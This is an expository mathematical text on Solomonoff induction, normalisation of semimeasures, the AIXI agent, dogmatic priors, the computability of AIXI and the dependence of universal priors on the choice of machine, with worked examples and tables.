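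A forum post, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, favours this interpretation because M makes endings likely after simple strings, whether or not the data is about to end. On a run of zeros, for example, M(0ⁿ) stays above a positive constant and the defect at 0ⁿ is at least a constant times m(n), so the forecast for an ending has peaks at powers of two and other lengths with short descriptions. These peaks come from the programs available on U, and we have no reason to expect real data to end at those lengths. The post makes the same objection to *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which equates the defect with the probability that an agent dies.

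Solomonoff regarded the missing probability as an artefact. In his view, a program that prints part of the data and then computes forever without printing more has produced no useful output, so he removed its probability from the forecasts.

### Solomonoff's normalisation

Normalisation scales the two forecasts of M at each node so that they add up to 1, as we did with the extension sum:

M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) · M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), with M_norm(root) = 1.

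In Campbell's example, the forecasts 1/2 and 1/6 become 3/4 and 1/4. Solomonoff notes that other methods are possible but prefers this one because it maximizes M_norm(x)/M(x). At a single node, it raises both forecasts by the same factor, and any other division would raise one of them by a smaller factor.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes an alternative called the measure mixture, which excludes from the start all programs that do not produce an infinite output. We compare the two methods on our earlier small machine, which produces a finite output only on input 11, where it outputs 01. In the table, we have divided all values for the measure mixture by 3/4, the total probability of infinite outputs.

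| x | Original value | Solomonoff's normalisation | Measure mixture, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| 00 | 9/16 | 9/16 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 1/12 |
| 010 | 1/32 | 5/32 | 1/24 |
| 011 | 1/32 | 5/32 | 1/24 |

After a 0, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 5/14 under Solomonoff's method and 1/10 under the measure mixture. Solomonoff's method counts the program 11 until it stops producing output, whereas the measure mixture never counts it. After 01, both methods give each possible next bit probability 1/2.

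The result also depends on whether we normalise before or after mixing. Suppose we give equal weight to a fair coin and a source that, at each step, either emits a 0 or ends, with probability 1/2 each. Both give n zeros the probability 2^(−n), so their weights stay equal on a run of zeros. The mixture's forecasts are 1/2 for a 0 and 1/4 for a 1, which normalise to 2/3 and 1/3 however long the run is. If we normalise the second source before mixing, it becomes "always 0", and after ten zeros the forecast for a 1 is only 1/2050. The forum post suggests that normalising each semimeasure first might be more natural.

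Solomonoff's method never lowers a forecast, so M_norm(x) ≥ M(x) for every x. As *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out, M_norm therefore inherits the domination property of M, and the convergence theorem holds for it too. We can also compare the errors directly. If d(x) is the relative entropy of M's forecasts at x and d′(x) is that of M_norm's, then

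d(x) = d′(x) + ln(1/(M(0 | x) + M(1 | x))).

The last term is never smaller than the missing share. For a computable measure μ, the expected total of d(x) is at most K(μ)·ln 2 plus a constant, and this bound applies to the errors of M_norm and the missing shares combined. For a source with a 100-bit description, the expected sum of the missing shares is therefore at most 69.3 plus a constant. Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications* states the same bound without the constant. Because the expected sum is finite, the missing share tends to zero with probability 1 on data from a computable source.

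Normalising never increases the relative entropy, but it can increase the squared error at a particular node. In Campbell's example, normalising raises the squared error from 0.111 to 0.125 if the true probabilities are 1/2 each, but reduces it from 0.069 to zero if they are 3/4 and 1/4.

After normalisation, we can no longer approximate the prior from below. M_norm is a measure, so if it were lower semicomputable, it would be computable. But M_norm dominates every computable measure, and no computable semimeasure does. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), we can still compute estimates that converge to M_norm, although they may rise and fall.

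Losing lower semicomputability matters little for prediction, because M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable either, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that predicting with M_norm is no harder than predicting with M.

### Patterns in selected bits

Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that a computable source generates the whole sequence. Lattimore and colleagues consider sequences in which only some of the bits follow a computable rule. In their main example, every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and need not come from any computable source, so the theorem does not cover every such sequence. It does apply if a fair coin chooses the odd-numbered bits, because the whole sequence then has a computable source.

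A similar problem arises in classification. Suppose the data consist of images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label for the character. A simple rule may give the label for each image even if no computable distribution generates the images. We want the predictor to learn the labels without having to learn to predict the images.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that M_norm can do this. Let f be a computable function that, for every string, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If f makes infinitely many predictions along some sequence and all of them are correct, then the probabilities M_norm gives to the predicted bits tend to 1.

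We can prove this from results in earlier sections. Let x be a prefix of the sequence after which f correctly predicts b, and let v be the other bit. The string xv ends with the first mistake of f. A string has only one first mistake, so the strings that end with one form a prefix-free set. A program can list this set because f gives an answer for every string. On such a set, M and m agree up to a constant factor. Changing the last bit of a string changes m by at most a constant factor, so

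M(xv) ≍ m(xv) ≍ m(xb).

M_norm therefore gives the wrong bit a probability of at most a constant times m(xb)/M(xb), which tends to zero along every sequence by the theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. The proof depends on the fact that m gives similar values to xb and xv, which also makes the ratios of m useless as forecasts.

M's forecast for v also tends to zero, since it is no larger than M_norm's. But its forecast for b may fail to tend to 1, because part of the probability can go missing. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues join strings like z end to end. Putting a fixed string x in front of z changes the values of M at z and its children by at most a factor that depends on x, so for large enough n, almost all the probability still goes missing after xz. Repeating this gives an infinite sequence on which the missing share comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

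Suppose we write every bit of this sequence twice. We can convert any program for the original sequence into a program for the doubled one that delays printing each copy until the next original bit is available. If the original program stops printing after k bits, the new program stops printing just before the copy of the k-th bit. Doubling the bits changes M by at most a constant factor, so the missing share before a copied bit is above some positive constant infinitely often. M's forecasts for the copied bits therefore do not converge to 1, even though each copy just repeats the previous bit.

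M can still be used to predict the copied bits. Lattimore and colleagues note that, on this sequence, the probability M assigns to the correct bit never falls below some positive constant. The probability it assigns to the wrong bit tends to zero, so guessing the more probable bit is eventually always right.

The theorem for M_norm also covers some rules that do not give an answer for every string, provided they give one for every prefix of the actual sequence. For example, suppose the data consist of halting programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. A rule can find each output bit by running the program, which always finishes because all the programs in the data halt. The probabilities that M_norm assigns to the correct output bits therefore tend to 1. Lattimore and colleagues leave open whether the theorem holds for rules that may also run forever at points in the sequence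 where they make no prediction.

They also suggest that the total error might be at most a constant times K(f), but Andreev and Kumok's later result rules this out. If v is the wrong bit after x, then M(xv) is at least a constant times m(xv), and m(xv) ≍ m(x), so M_norm gives v a probability of at least a constant times m(x)/M(x). Andreev and Kumok found a sequence for which the sum of m(x)/M(x) over its prefixes x is infinite. Doubling each bit of the sequence changes m and M by at most constant factors, so the probabilities that M_norm gives to wrong copies on the doubled sequence also have an infinite sum. This argument does not rule out a finite sum for the squared errors.

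### The case for and against normalising

Campbell argues that normalisation is unnecessary and makes the theory less elegant. M_norm assigns zero probability to a sequence ending at any point, so it does not dominate sources that can end. He adds that no real process is certain to run forever, since the second law of thermodynamics suggests that every source of data will eventually stop.

But we can use M_norm without assuming that the data never end. Its forecasts are M's probabilities for a 0 and a 1, given that another bit arrives. If we only want to know which bit comes next, Campbell's method and Solomonoff's agree. They differ if we want the probability of an ending, or of a long continuation, because the data may end before completing it.

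The sequence built from the strings z causes a problem for Campbell's interpretation. M infinitely often assigns a probability close to 1 to the data ending, but the data continue every time. The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because the sequence has no computable source. According to the forum post, the result makes more sense if the missing probability represents an absence of forecasts. Normalisation then gives the share of the programs that make no forecast to the programs that still make one, which should help when none of the hypotheses is true.

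Campbell also objects that there are several ways to normalise and no compelling reason to prefer one. The table above supports him, since the choice changed one forecast from 5/14 to 1/10. He cites Robert Solovay's related objection that every method changes the relative probabilities along some sequence by an unbounded factor. For Solomonoff's method, this happens along the sequence built from the strings z, because M_norm(x)/M(x) grows by a large factor each time almost all the probability goes missing. But on data from a computable source, this ratio stays bounded with probability 1.

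The unnormalised M is more convenient for proofs, because we can approximate it from below and it belongs to the class of semimeasures that it mixes. M_norm has better guarantees for forecasting the next bit. If endings matter and we can observe them, we can add an end marker to the alphabet and normalise over all three symbols. A computable source that may end then becomes a computable measure, which the normalised prior dominates.

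## Both priors inside the AIXI agent

Unlike a predictor's forecasts, an agent's actions partly determine what it observes next. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method to agents. It mixes all lower semicomputable environments, as M mixes sources, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The string prior weights the environments, and each environment is a continuous semimeasure that gives the probabilities of the agent's observations.

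### The formula

At each step t, the agent chooses an action a_t from a finite set, and the environment then returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history so far. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two machines, each of which reads what the other writes.

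An environment ν gives the percepts e₁…e_k the probability ν(e₁…e_k ‖ a₁…a_k) if the agent takes the actions a₁…a_k. For any fixed sequence of actions, this is a continuous semimeasure on a tree in which every node has one child for each possible percept. Environments must also be chronological, which means that the probability of the first k percepts cannot depend on later actions. AIXI mixes all the lower semicomputable environments of this kind:

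ξ(e₁…e_k ‖ a₁…a_k) = Σ 2^(−K(ν))·ν(e₁…e_k ‖ a₁…a_k).

If the agent has a lifetime of N steps, its action at step t is the a_t that attains the first maximum in

max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_N)·ξ(e₁…e_N ‖ a₁…a_N).

Each maximum is over one of the actions a_t, …, a_N, and the sum after it is over the possible percepts that follow that action. We can read the formula from the inside out.

1. Each environment ν gives a probability to the whole run of percepts, given the actions. This is a value on a tree, like M(x).
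2. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) combine the environments into ξ. As in Levin's mixture, each weight is ≍ m(i), where i is the position of ν in the list, so this is where the string prior enters.
3. We multiply by the total reward and sum over the last percept e_N, which averages over what might happen after the last action. The maximum then selects the best last action for each possible history.
4. We repeat the averaging and maximising for step N − 1, and so on back to the present.

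The percepts the agent has already received are the same in every term. An environment that gave them a low probability contributes little to ξ, so the formula applies Bayes' rule without a separate learning step.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose only two environments matter, ν₁ and ν₂. Action α always gives a reward of 1/2 in both. Action β always gives 0 in ν₁ and 1 in ν₂. The description of ν₂ is two bits longer than that of ν₁, so the normalized weights are 4/5 for ν₁ and 1/5 for ν₂.

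If the agent tries β first, it learns from the reward which environment it is in. With probability 1/5 it receives 1 and continues with β, for a total of N. With probability 4/5 it receives 0 and switches to α, for a total of (N − 1)/2. The expected total is (3N − 2)/5, compared with N/2 if the agent always takes α.

| Lifetime N | Always α | β first, then the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
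| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.6 |

With a lifetime of five steps or more, AIXI tries β, even though β has the lower expected reward on the first step. The formula has no separate rule for exploration. It accounts for what the agent could learn from β because the later maxima depend on earlier percepts.

### Other priors over histories

If we replaced ξ with a string prior over complete histories, we could give a prefix machine the actions so far as side information and forecast the next percept by dividing one value of m by another. As with the next bit, the values for any two possible next percepts differ by at most a constant factor C. If the only percepts are the rewards 0 and 1 and C is 1,024, no forecast can give either reward a probability above 1024/1025.

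The agent multiplies these forecasts when it evaluates a plan. Suppose α has yielded a reward of 1 on each of a million steps. Under the string prior, the probability that it yields 1 on each of the next 10,000 steps would be at most (1024/1025)^10000, or about 0.00006. Under ξ, this probability tends to 1 as the history grows, provided the agent keeps taking α. On a version of Hutter's machine whose forecasts do not depend on the data, the string prior would forecast a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 after every action. All plans would then have the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour would depend only on how it breaks ties.

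For prediction, we could repair the string prior by fixing a horizon N and adding up the values of complete strings of that length. With an agent, this causes a new problem, because a machine that receives all N actions at once can print a first percept that depends on the last action. The probability of e₁ would then depend on a_N, and the agent would plan its later actions as if they could change earlier percepts. Chronological machines avoid this by printing e_k before they read a_{k+1}.

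Another idea is to apply M itself to the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂… as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this agent, which they call joint AIXI. Its prior treats the agent's own actions as data to explain, so those actions change the weights of the hypotheses. In their example, the environment returns the agent's last action as the percept. By the earlier result on doubled sequences, M's forecasts for these copies do not converge to 1 for some sequence of actions. The mixture ξ avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given and contains the copying environment with some fixed weight, so the probability it assigns to the copies never falls below that weight.

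Normalising M lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic environment in the class that never stops producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether this extends to random environments. They also point out that an adversary chooses the bad action sequence, and that joint AIXI might never choose it.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent called AIQI. It predicts its total reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of a small fraction, instead of modeling the environment.

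### Why good forecasts do not guarantee good actions

For an agent with an unlimited lifetime, we multiply the reward at step k by a discount γ_k, choosing discounts with a finite sum. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward, divided by the sum of the remaining discounts so that the value lies between 0 and 1.

In the two-action example, let γ_k = 2^(−k). Always taking α has value 1/2, while trying β first has value 1/5 + 4/5·1/4 = 2/5, so the agent takes α at the first step. Both environments predicted the reward of 1/2, so the weights stay at 4/5 and 1/5. The agent then faces the same choice at every step and always takes α. If the true environment is ν₂, the agent's forecasts for α are all correct, but it receives only half the reward it could have had.

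This cannot happen in pure prediction, where each new bit tests every hypothesis. An agent tests hypotheses only on the consequences of the actions it takes, so only a weaker form of the convergence theorem holds for AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. Its estimates for actions it does not take have no such guarantee.

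The initial weights can therefore affect the agent's actions forever. On another universal machine, the description of ν₂ might be the shorter one by two bits, and the agent would then take β immediately. A difference of a few bits adds only a bounded amount to a predictor's total error, but here it determines whether the agent ever discovers the better action.

### Priors that hold AIXI to a fixed policy

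Leike and Hutter turn this weakness into a general construction. For any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and small ε > 0, they define an environment ν as follows.

- As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ.
- After the first action that differs from π, including the step of that action, ν pays 0 for ever.

Then they mix ν with ξ:

ξ′ = (1/2)·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

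ξ′ is also universal because it contains a positive multiple of ξ. ν and ξ give the same probabilities to every percept while the agent follows π, so no data can change their relative weights. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, remain 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

If the agent deviates from π, it expects zero reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The value of following π is the same under ξ′ as under ξ. AIXI with the prior ξ′ therefore follows π as long as the value of π under ξ exceeds ε. For ε = 0.01, the agent abandons π only if it expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward from following it. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

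The universal machine behind ξ′ can simulate the original machine with about log(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. For the original machine to simulate the one behind ξ′, the extra bits must also include a description of π. Constants of this size are normally harmless in the theory.

Suppose an agent must predict a sequence, earning a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and π gets every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that considers only the next reward succeeds, because whenever π is about to give a wrong bit, the agent expects almost no reward from following π and so expects to lose almost nothing by deviating.

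In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike extends the result to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. For each environment in the class, he gives most of the weight to a copy that penalizes every deviation from the policy π but otherwise behaves identically.

A second construction makes AIXI indifferent to its own actions. For an agent with a lifetime of N steps and two actions, 0 and 1, Leike and Hutter change the universal machine so that the first N bits of each program act as a mask. At each step where the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All 2^N masks have the same weight, so the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities of the percepts, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of N bits or fewer and a new one must be built for each lifetime.

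According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This average depends on the universal machine that defines the weights. To show how much, Leike and Hutter consider an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. They give this environment a weight of 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 over the old mixture. Under the new weights, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

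Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including AIXI, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Given two different policies, we find a history after which they choose different actions. We then construct an environment that reproduces this history and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in this environment, so it cannot do at least as well in every environment.

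Exploration can reduce the influence of the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random using its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. In our example, each draw selects ν₂ with probability 1/5, so the agent eventually tries β. Leike and Hutter point to the agent BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero on every universal machine. But BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. If one of these actions leads into a trap it can't escape, its average shortfall can still tend to zero, because it only has to behave optimally inside the trap.

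Bayesian agents do become optimal without extra exploration in some smaller classes of environments. Leike and Hutter mention agents that plan further and further ahead in environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always return to any state. Such an agent can recover from its mistakes, and it eventually has enough time to benefit from what it learns.

### Endings as death or as ignorance

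Some environments may stop producing percepts, so their forecasts, like those of M, can have a defect.

In the formula for a lifetime of N steps, a history that stops early contributes nothing, not even the rewards already received. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives the example of an action α that pays 1, after which the environment ends, and an action β that pays a tiny amount, after which the environment continues for ever without paying again. The formula chooses β. To include all the rewards that the agent receives, we multiply each one by the probability of reaching it:

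value = Σ γ_k·r_k·ν(e₁…e_k ‖ a₁…a_k), where the sum runs over all k and all percepts e₁…e_k.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets the defect as the probability that the agent dies. If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to act on, so the interaction ends. The paper proves that, with the value above, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. The reward for death is therefore 0 even though nobody chose that value, and it stays at 0 if we shift the other rewards.

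We can see the effect in an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A safe action pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before paying. With γ_k = 2^(−k), always taking the safe action has the value 1, and always taking the risky one has the value

2·(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Subtracting 3 from both rewards means that the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. If no environment could end, this would lower the value of every policy by 3 and leave the agent's choices unchanged. Here the risky policy becomes the better one, because its value falls by only 1, to −1/3, while the value of the safe policy falls by 3, to −2. The risky policy's value falls less because the agent expects to collect far fewer of the negative rewards under it.

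*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if the other rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. The paper tentatively suggests negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became able to, but notes that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

The proof does not cover AIXI, which has to learn how dangerous its environment is and can learn only from histories in which it survives. Suppose an environment ends with probability 0.1 at every step, and compare it with its normalised version, which never ends. After the agent survives 50 steps, the weight of the dangerous environment relative to the safe one has fallen by a factor of about 200. Only the agent's death could favour the dangerous environment, and the agent learns nothing after it dies. Along a history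 that never ends, AIXI's estimate of the probability of death tends to zero with probability 1. But if it has always avoided a cliff, it may still predict that jumping would be fatal.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* instead treats the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues. To calculate an expected utility in this case, the paper uses the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility u is

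∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the value of ν on the set of infinite histories with utility at least b. The probability missing after a history x counts towards this set only if every continuation of x belongs to it. The integral therefore assigns the missing probability the utility of the worst continuation of x.

In the example, the worst continuation pays 1 at every remaining step, since the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. If V is the value of always taking the risky action, then

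V = (1/2)·(1 + V/2) + (1/2)·1,

which gives V = 4/3. After we subtract 3 from both rewards, V is −5/3, exactly 3 lower.

| Policy and reading | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | −2 |
| Always risky, defect as death | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Always risky, defect as ignorance | 4/3 | −5/3 |

If we interpret the defect as ignorance, the agent prefers the risky policy in both cases, so shifting the rewards does not affect its choice. The two interpretations give the same values if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives reward 0 forever, just as death does. We therefore don't have to choose between them for AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1, including 0.

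The death reading suits an environment that can destroy the agent, and semimeasures can represent any sequence of death probabilities. But *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that the defect tends to match the agent's actual chance of dying. The ignorance reading does not assume such a match. It also has the technical advantage that the best achievable Choquet value is lower semicomputable whenever the utility is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, whereas under the death reading negative rewards can make the value fail to be lower semicomputable. However, according to the paper, ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and it suggests looking for a well-founded normalisation instead. Solomonoff's normalisation would give the risky policy the value 2, as if the environment could never end.

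### How far AIXI is from computable

No version of AIXI is computable, on any universal machine. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves this by contradiction. Suppose AIXI's policy were computable. Then there would be a computable environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows this policy and reward 1 forever once it deviates. This environment would have some positive weight w in the mixture. In it, AIXI would follow its policy, receive only zeros, and learn to expect a value close to 0, eventually below w. But deviating would have a value of at least w, since the environment agrees with all the data so far, so AIXI's policy would not be optimal.

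The next question is whether we can approximate AIXI in the limit. A policy is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses for each action that eventually settles on the right one, even if we cannot tell when it has settled. Equivalently, a program can compute the policy with a first-level oracle, which solves the halting problem for ordinary machines. A second-level oracle solves the halting problem for machines that have a first-level oracle, and so on. The table gives the level of oracle that is always enough.

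| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of N steps | 2 | 1 |
| Unlimited lifetime, counting only histories that never end | 3 | 2 |
| Unlimited lifetime, counting every reward received | 2 | 1 |

Exact optimality needs a higher level because the agent has to recognise ties. Approximating two values more and more closely eventually shows which is larger if they differ, but it can never confirm that they are equal. Accepting an action within ε of the best avoids this problem.

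The second row is the original definition for an unlimited lifetime. It needs a higher level because we have to determine which histories continue forever. On some universal machines, even its approximately optimal version is not limit computable, which contradicts the claim in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is limit computable. The third row uses the value introduced above, which weights each reward by the probability of reaching it.

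AIXI's policy is therefore harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its own behaviour lies outside its class of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter favour a variant, reflective AIXI, which extends the class with machines that can query an oracle about one another's output. The agent then belongs to the same class as its environments. A suitable oracle is limit computable, so we can approximate the agent in the limit, although its computation time still has no bound.

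Hutter also constructs a computable agent, AIXItl, and argues that it is effectively more intelligent than any other agent whose program has at most l bits and runs for at most t steps. Its computation time is on the order of t·2^l. For 100-bit programs, it would take about 10^30 times as long as the agents it outperforms.

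## What the universal priors cannot do

The guarantees we have proved for m and M contain constants that depend on the universal machine, and we cannot compute either prior exactly. The convergence theorem also assumes that a computable source generates the data. Defenders of the theory have answered each of these points, but some of their answers conflict.

### The choice of universal machine

Suppose that U and V are universal monotone machines and that a 100-bit program makes U imitate V. Fair coin tosses begin with this program with probability 2^(−100), so

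M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−100)·M_V(x) for every string x.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the general inequality, in which any monotone machine can replace V and the exponent is the length of that machine's codeword. We can measure a prior's performance by its log loss, the sum of −log of its forecasts for the bits that occur. If V can also imitate U with a 100-bit program, the two priors' log losses never differ by more than 100 bits, which over a million bits of data averages at most 0.0001 bits per forecast.

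But a factor of 2^100 can outweigh a lot of evidence. Suppose V gives weight 1/4 to a fair coin and 1/4 to a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.6. U also gives the fair coin 1/4, but it includes the biased coin only by simulating V, so the biased coin's weight is 2^(−102). If the data come from the biased coin, each toss favours it by 0.029 bits on average, and the two posterior weights become equal after about 3,400 tosses. For a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.51, this takes about 350,000 tosses.

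Given any universal machine U and any increasing numbers n₁, …, n₁₀₀, we can also build a machine V whose errors occur at those steps.

- If the input begins with k − 1 ones and then a 0, for some k from 1 to 100, V writes n_k zeros and then ones for ever.
- If the input begins with 100 ones, V runs U on the rest.

Suppose the source emits only zeros. After n_k zeros, the programs that write a 1 next have a total weight of at least 2^(−k), and those that write another 0 have a total weight below 2^(−k). So if we guess the more probable bit, we guess wrong at all 100 chosen steps. After the last of these steps, V gives the same forecasts as U.

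We could instead use all 100 bits on a single step. If its input begins with a 0, V writes a thousand zeros and then ones forever. It runs U only after reading 100 ones. After a thousand zeros, V then predicts a 1 with probability above 1 − 2^(−99).

Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff induction* that it matters whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and let the data grow, the difference in log loss per bit tends to zero. If we fix the data and then choose the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the data can take any value. On data from a computable source, the forecasts of any two tree priors converge to the truth, and so to each other, with probability 1. Yet for each pair there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

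The best reply is to count as predictions of the theory only those that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this position and notes that it is already normal practice in algorithmic information theory, whose theorems hold for every such machine. Under this restriction, the theory still predicts that the probability of another 0 tends to 1 along an endless run of zeros, but it makes no prediction about the next bit after exactly a thousand zeros.

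*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* shows that averaging over all universal machines gives the same class of priors again, so it does not avoid the choice of machine. The average requires weights for the machines, and each choice of weights is equivalent to choosing a single machine. If some machines are more natural than others, we need a separate argument to identify them.

The choice of machine affects m in the same way. If programs for each machine can be translated to the other with 100 extra bits, K(x) can differ by up to 100 bits between the two machines, so compressing x by 50 bits on one of them is weak evidence that x has a pattern. The effect can be permanent for an agent such as AIXI, because a bad prior can stop it from ever trying a better action.

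### Indifference and Occam's razor

Solomonoff gave two reasons for feeding the universal machine fair coin tosses. All inputs of a given length then have the same probability, which seems right if we have no reason to prefer one to another. Shorter inputs also have higher probabilities than longer ones, in line with Occam's razor.

Sterkenburg's theorem in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* weakens both reasons. Take any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and use it instead of the fair coin to supply the input. As U ranges over all universal machines, the output distributions form exactly the class of tree priors that we get from fair tosses. (The only restriction is that the input measure must give every codeword of U a positive probability.)

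For example, let the input come from a coin that shows 0 with probability 2/3. Inputs of equal length then need not be equally probable, since 00 has probability 4/9 and 11 has probability 1/9. Shorter inputs need not be more probable either, since 0000 has probability 16/81, which is more than that of 11. Yet some other universal machine produces the same tree prior from fair tosses.

The input of U begins with a codeword cᵢ, which selects the machine Tᵢ. With biased coin tosses, each codeword still has a positive probability, and together the machines Tᵢ still produce every lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure. The output distribution is therefore a universal mixture, and Wood, Sunehag and Hutter showed that every universal mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some machine with fair tosses. If the input bits depend on one another, the proof also requires a fixed-point theorem from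 computability theory. The same result holds for prefix machines and the string prior.

The theorem is about the whole class of priors. On one fixed machine, changing the coin usually changes the prior, but switching machines and keeping the original coin could produce the same change. Choosing a fair coin is therefore no more neutral than choosing a particular machine.

Sterkenburg also proves that, for any given tree prior, there is a non-universal machine that produces it from fair coin tosses. On the machine he constructs, no constant bounds how much longer a string's shortest program can be than on a given universal machine. M(x) can therefore be high because x has many long programs, as well as because it has a short one.

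According to Sterkenburg, Hutter's argument for the weights 2^(−K(i)) in a universal mixture does not single out any prior. Hutter argued that these weights are the best ones because no other lower semicomputable weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. But every universal mixture gives some weight w to Levin's mixture, which is one of the semimeasures in the list. If we divide w among the components of Levin's mixture, the prior stays the same, and each semimeasure νᵢ has a weight of at least w·2^(−K(i)).

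Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, concludes that the proposed justification of Occam's razor through universal prediction fails. M does have a stronger guarantee for simple sources, because the bound on its total error is smaller for sources with short descriptions. But the convergence theorem follows from domination, which does not depend on how we represent M. Any mixture over infinitely many sources also has to give most of them tiny weights, whether or not the ones with the most weight look simple to us.

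### No computable predictor is universal

For every computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence that p never learns, and we can build it one bit at a time. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic.

1. Compute p's forecast for a 1, given the bits so far, to within 0.01.
2. If the result is 1/2 or more, write a 0. Otherwise, write a 1.
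3. Return to step 1.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. In both cases, p assigns a probability of at most 0.51 to the bit we write, so its forecasts for the correct bits never approach 1. After a thousand bits, p has assigned the data a probability of at most 0.51^1000, or about 10^(−292).

For example, the sequence 010101… defeats Laplace's rule. On this sequence, the rule's forecasts for a 1 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They depend only on how many zeros and ones have appeared, not on their order, so the rule never learns the alternation.

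The program for the sequence consists of a program for p and a short loop. If we predict this sequence with M, we therefore make at most K(p) + c errors, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for p and c is a constant. So each computable predictor fails on a sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself, but M learns that sequence.

The construction does not work against M, because step 1 would require computing M's forecasts to within 0.01. We can approximate M(xb) and M(x) from below, but the forecast is their ratio, which may rise or fall as the approximations improve. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* contains the first proof that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg's shorter proof assumes that they are lower semicomputable and builds another sequence.

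1. Approximate M's forecasts for a 1 after the string so far, after that string and a 1, after that string and 11, and so on, until one of them exceeds 1/2.
2. Add that number of ones to the string, and then a 0.
3. Return to step 1.

The search in step 1 always succeeds, because the string followed by endless ones is a computable sequence, and on any computable sequence M's probability for the correct next bit converges to 1. The whole constructed sequence is therefore computable, so the same convergence must hold for it. But infinitely often, M gives a 1 a probability above 1/2 just before a 0, which is a contradiction.

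| Function | Best approximation by a program |
|---|---|
| m(x) and M(x) | From below |
| K(x) and KM(x) | From above |
| M's forecasts | In the limit, with estimates that may rise and fall |
| Normalised M and its forecasts | In the limit, with estimates that may rise and fall |
| Measure mixture, which counts only infinite outputs | None, on some universal machines |

The limit on computable predictors also applies to m. Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003) extends the result to discrete semimeasures, showing that no computable discrete semimeasure dominates all computable measures.

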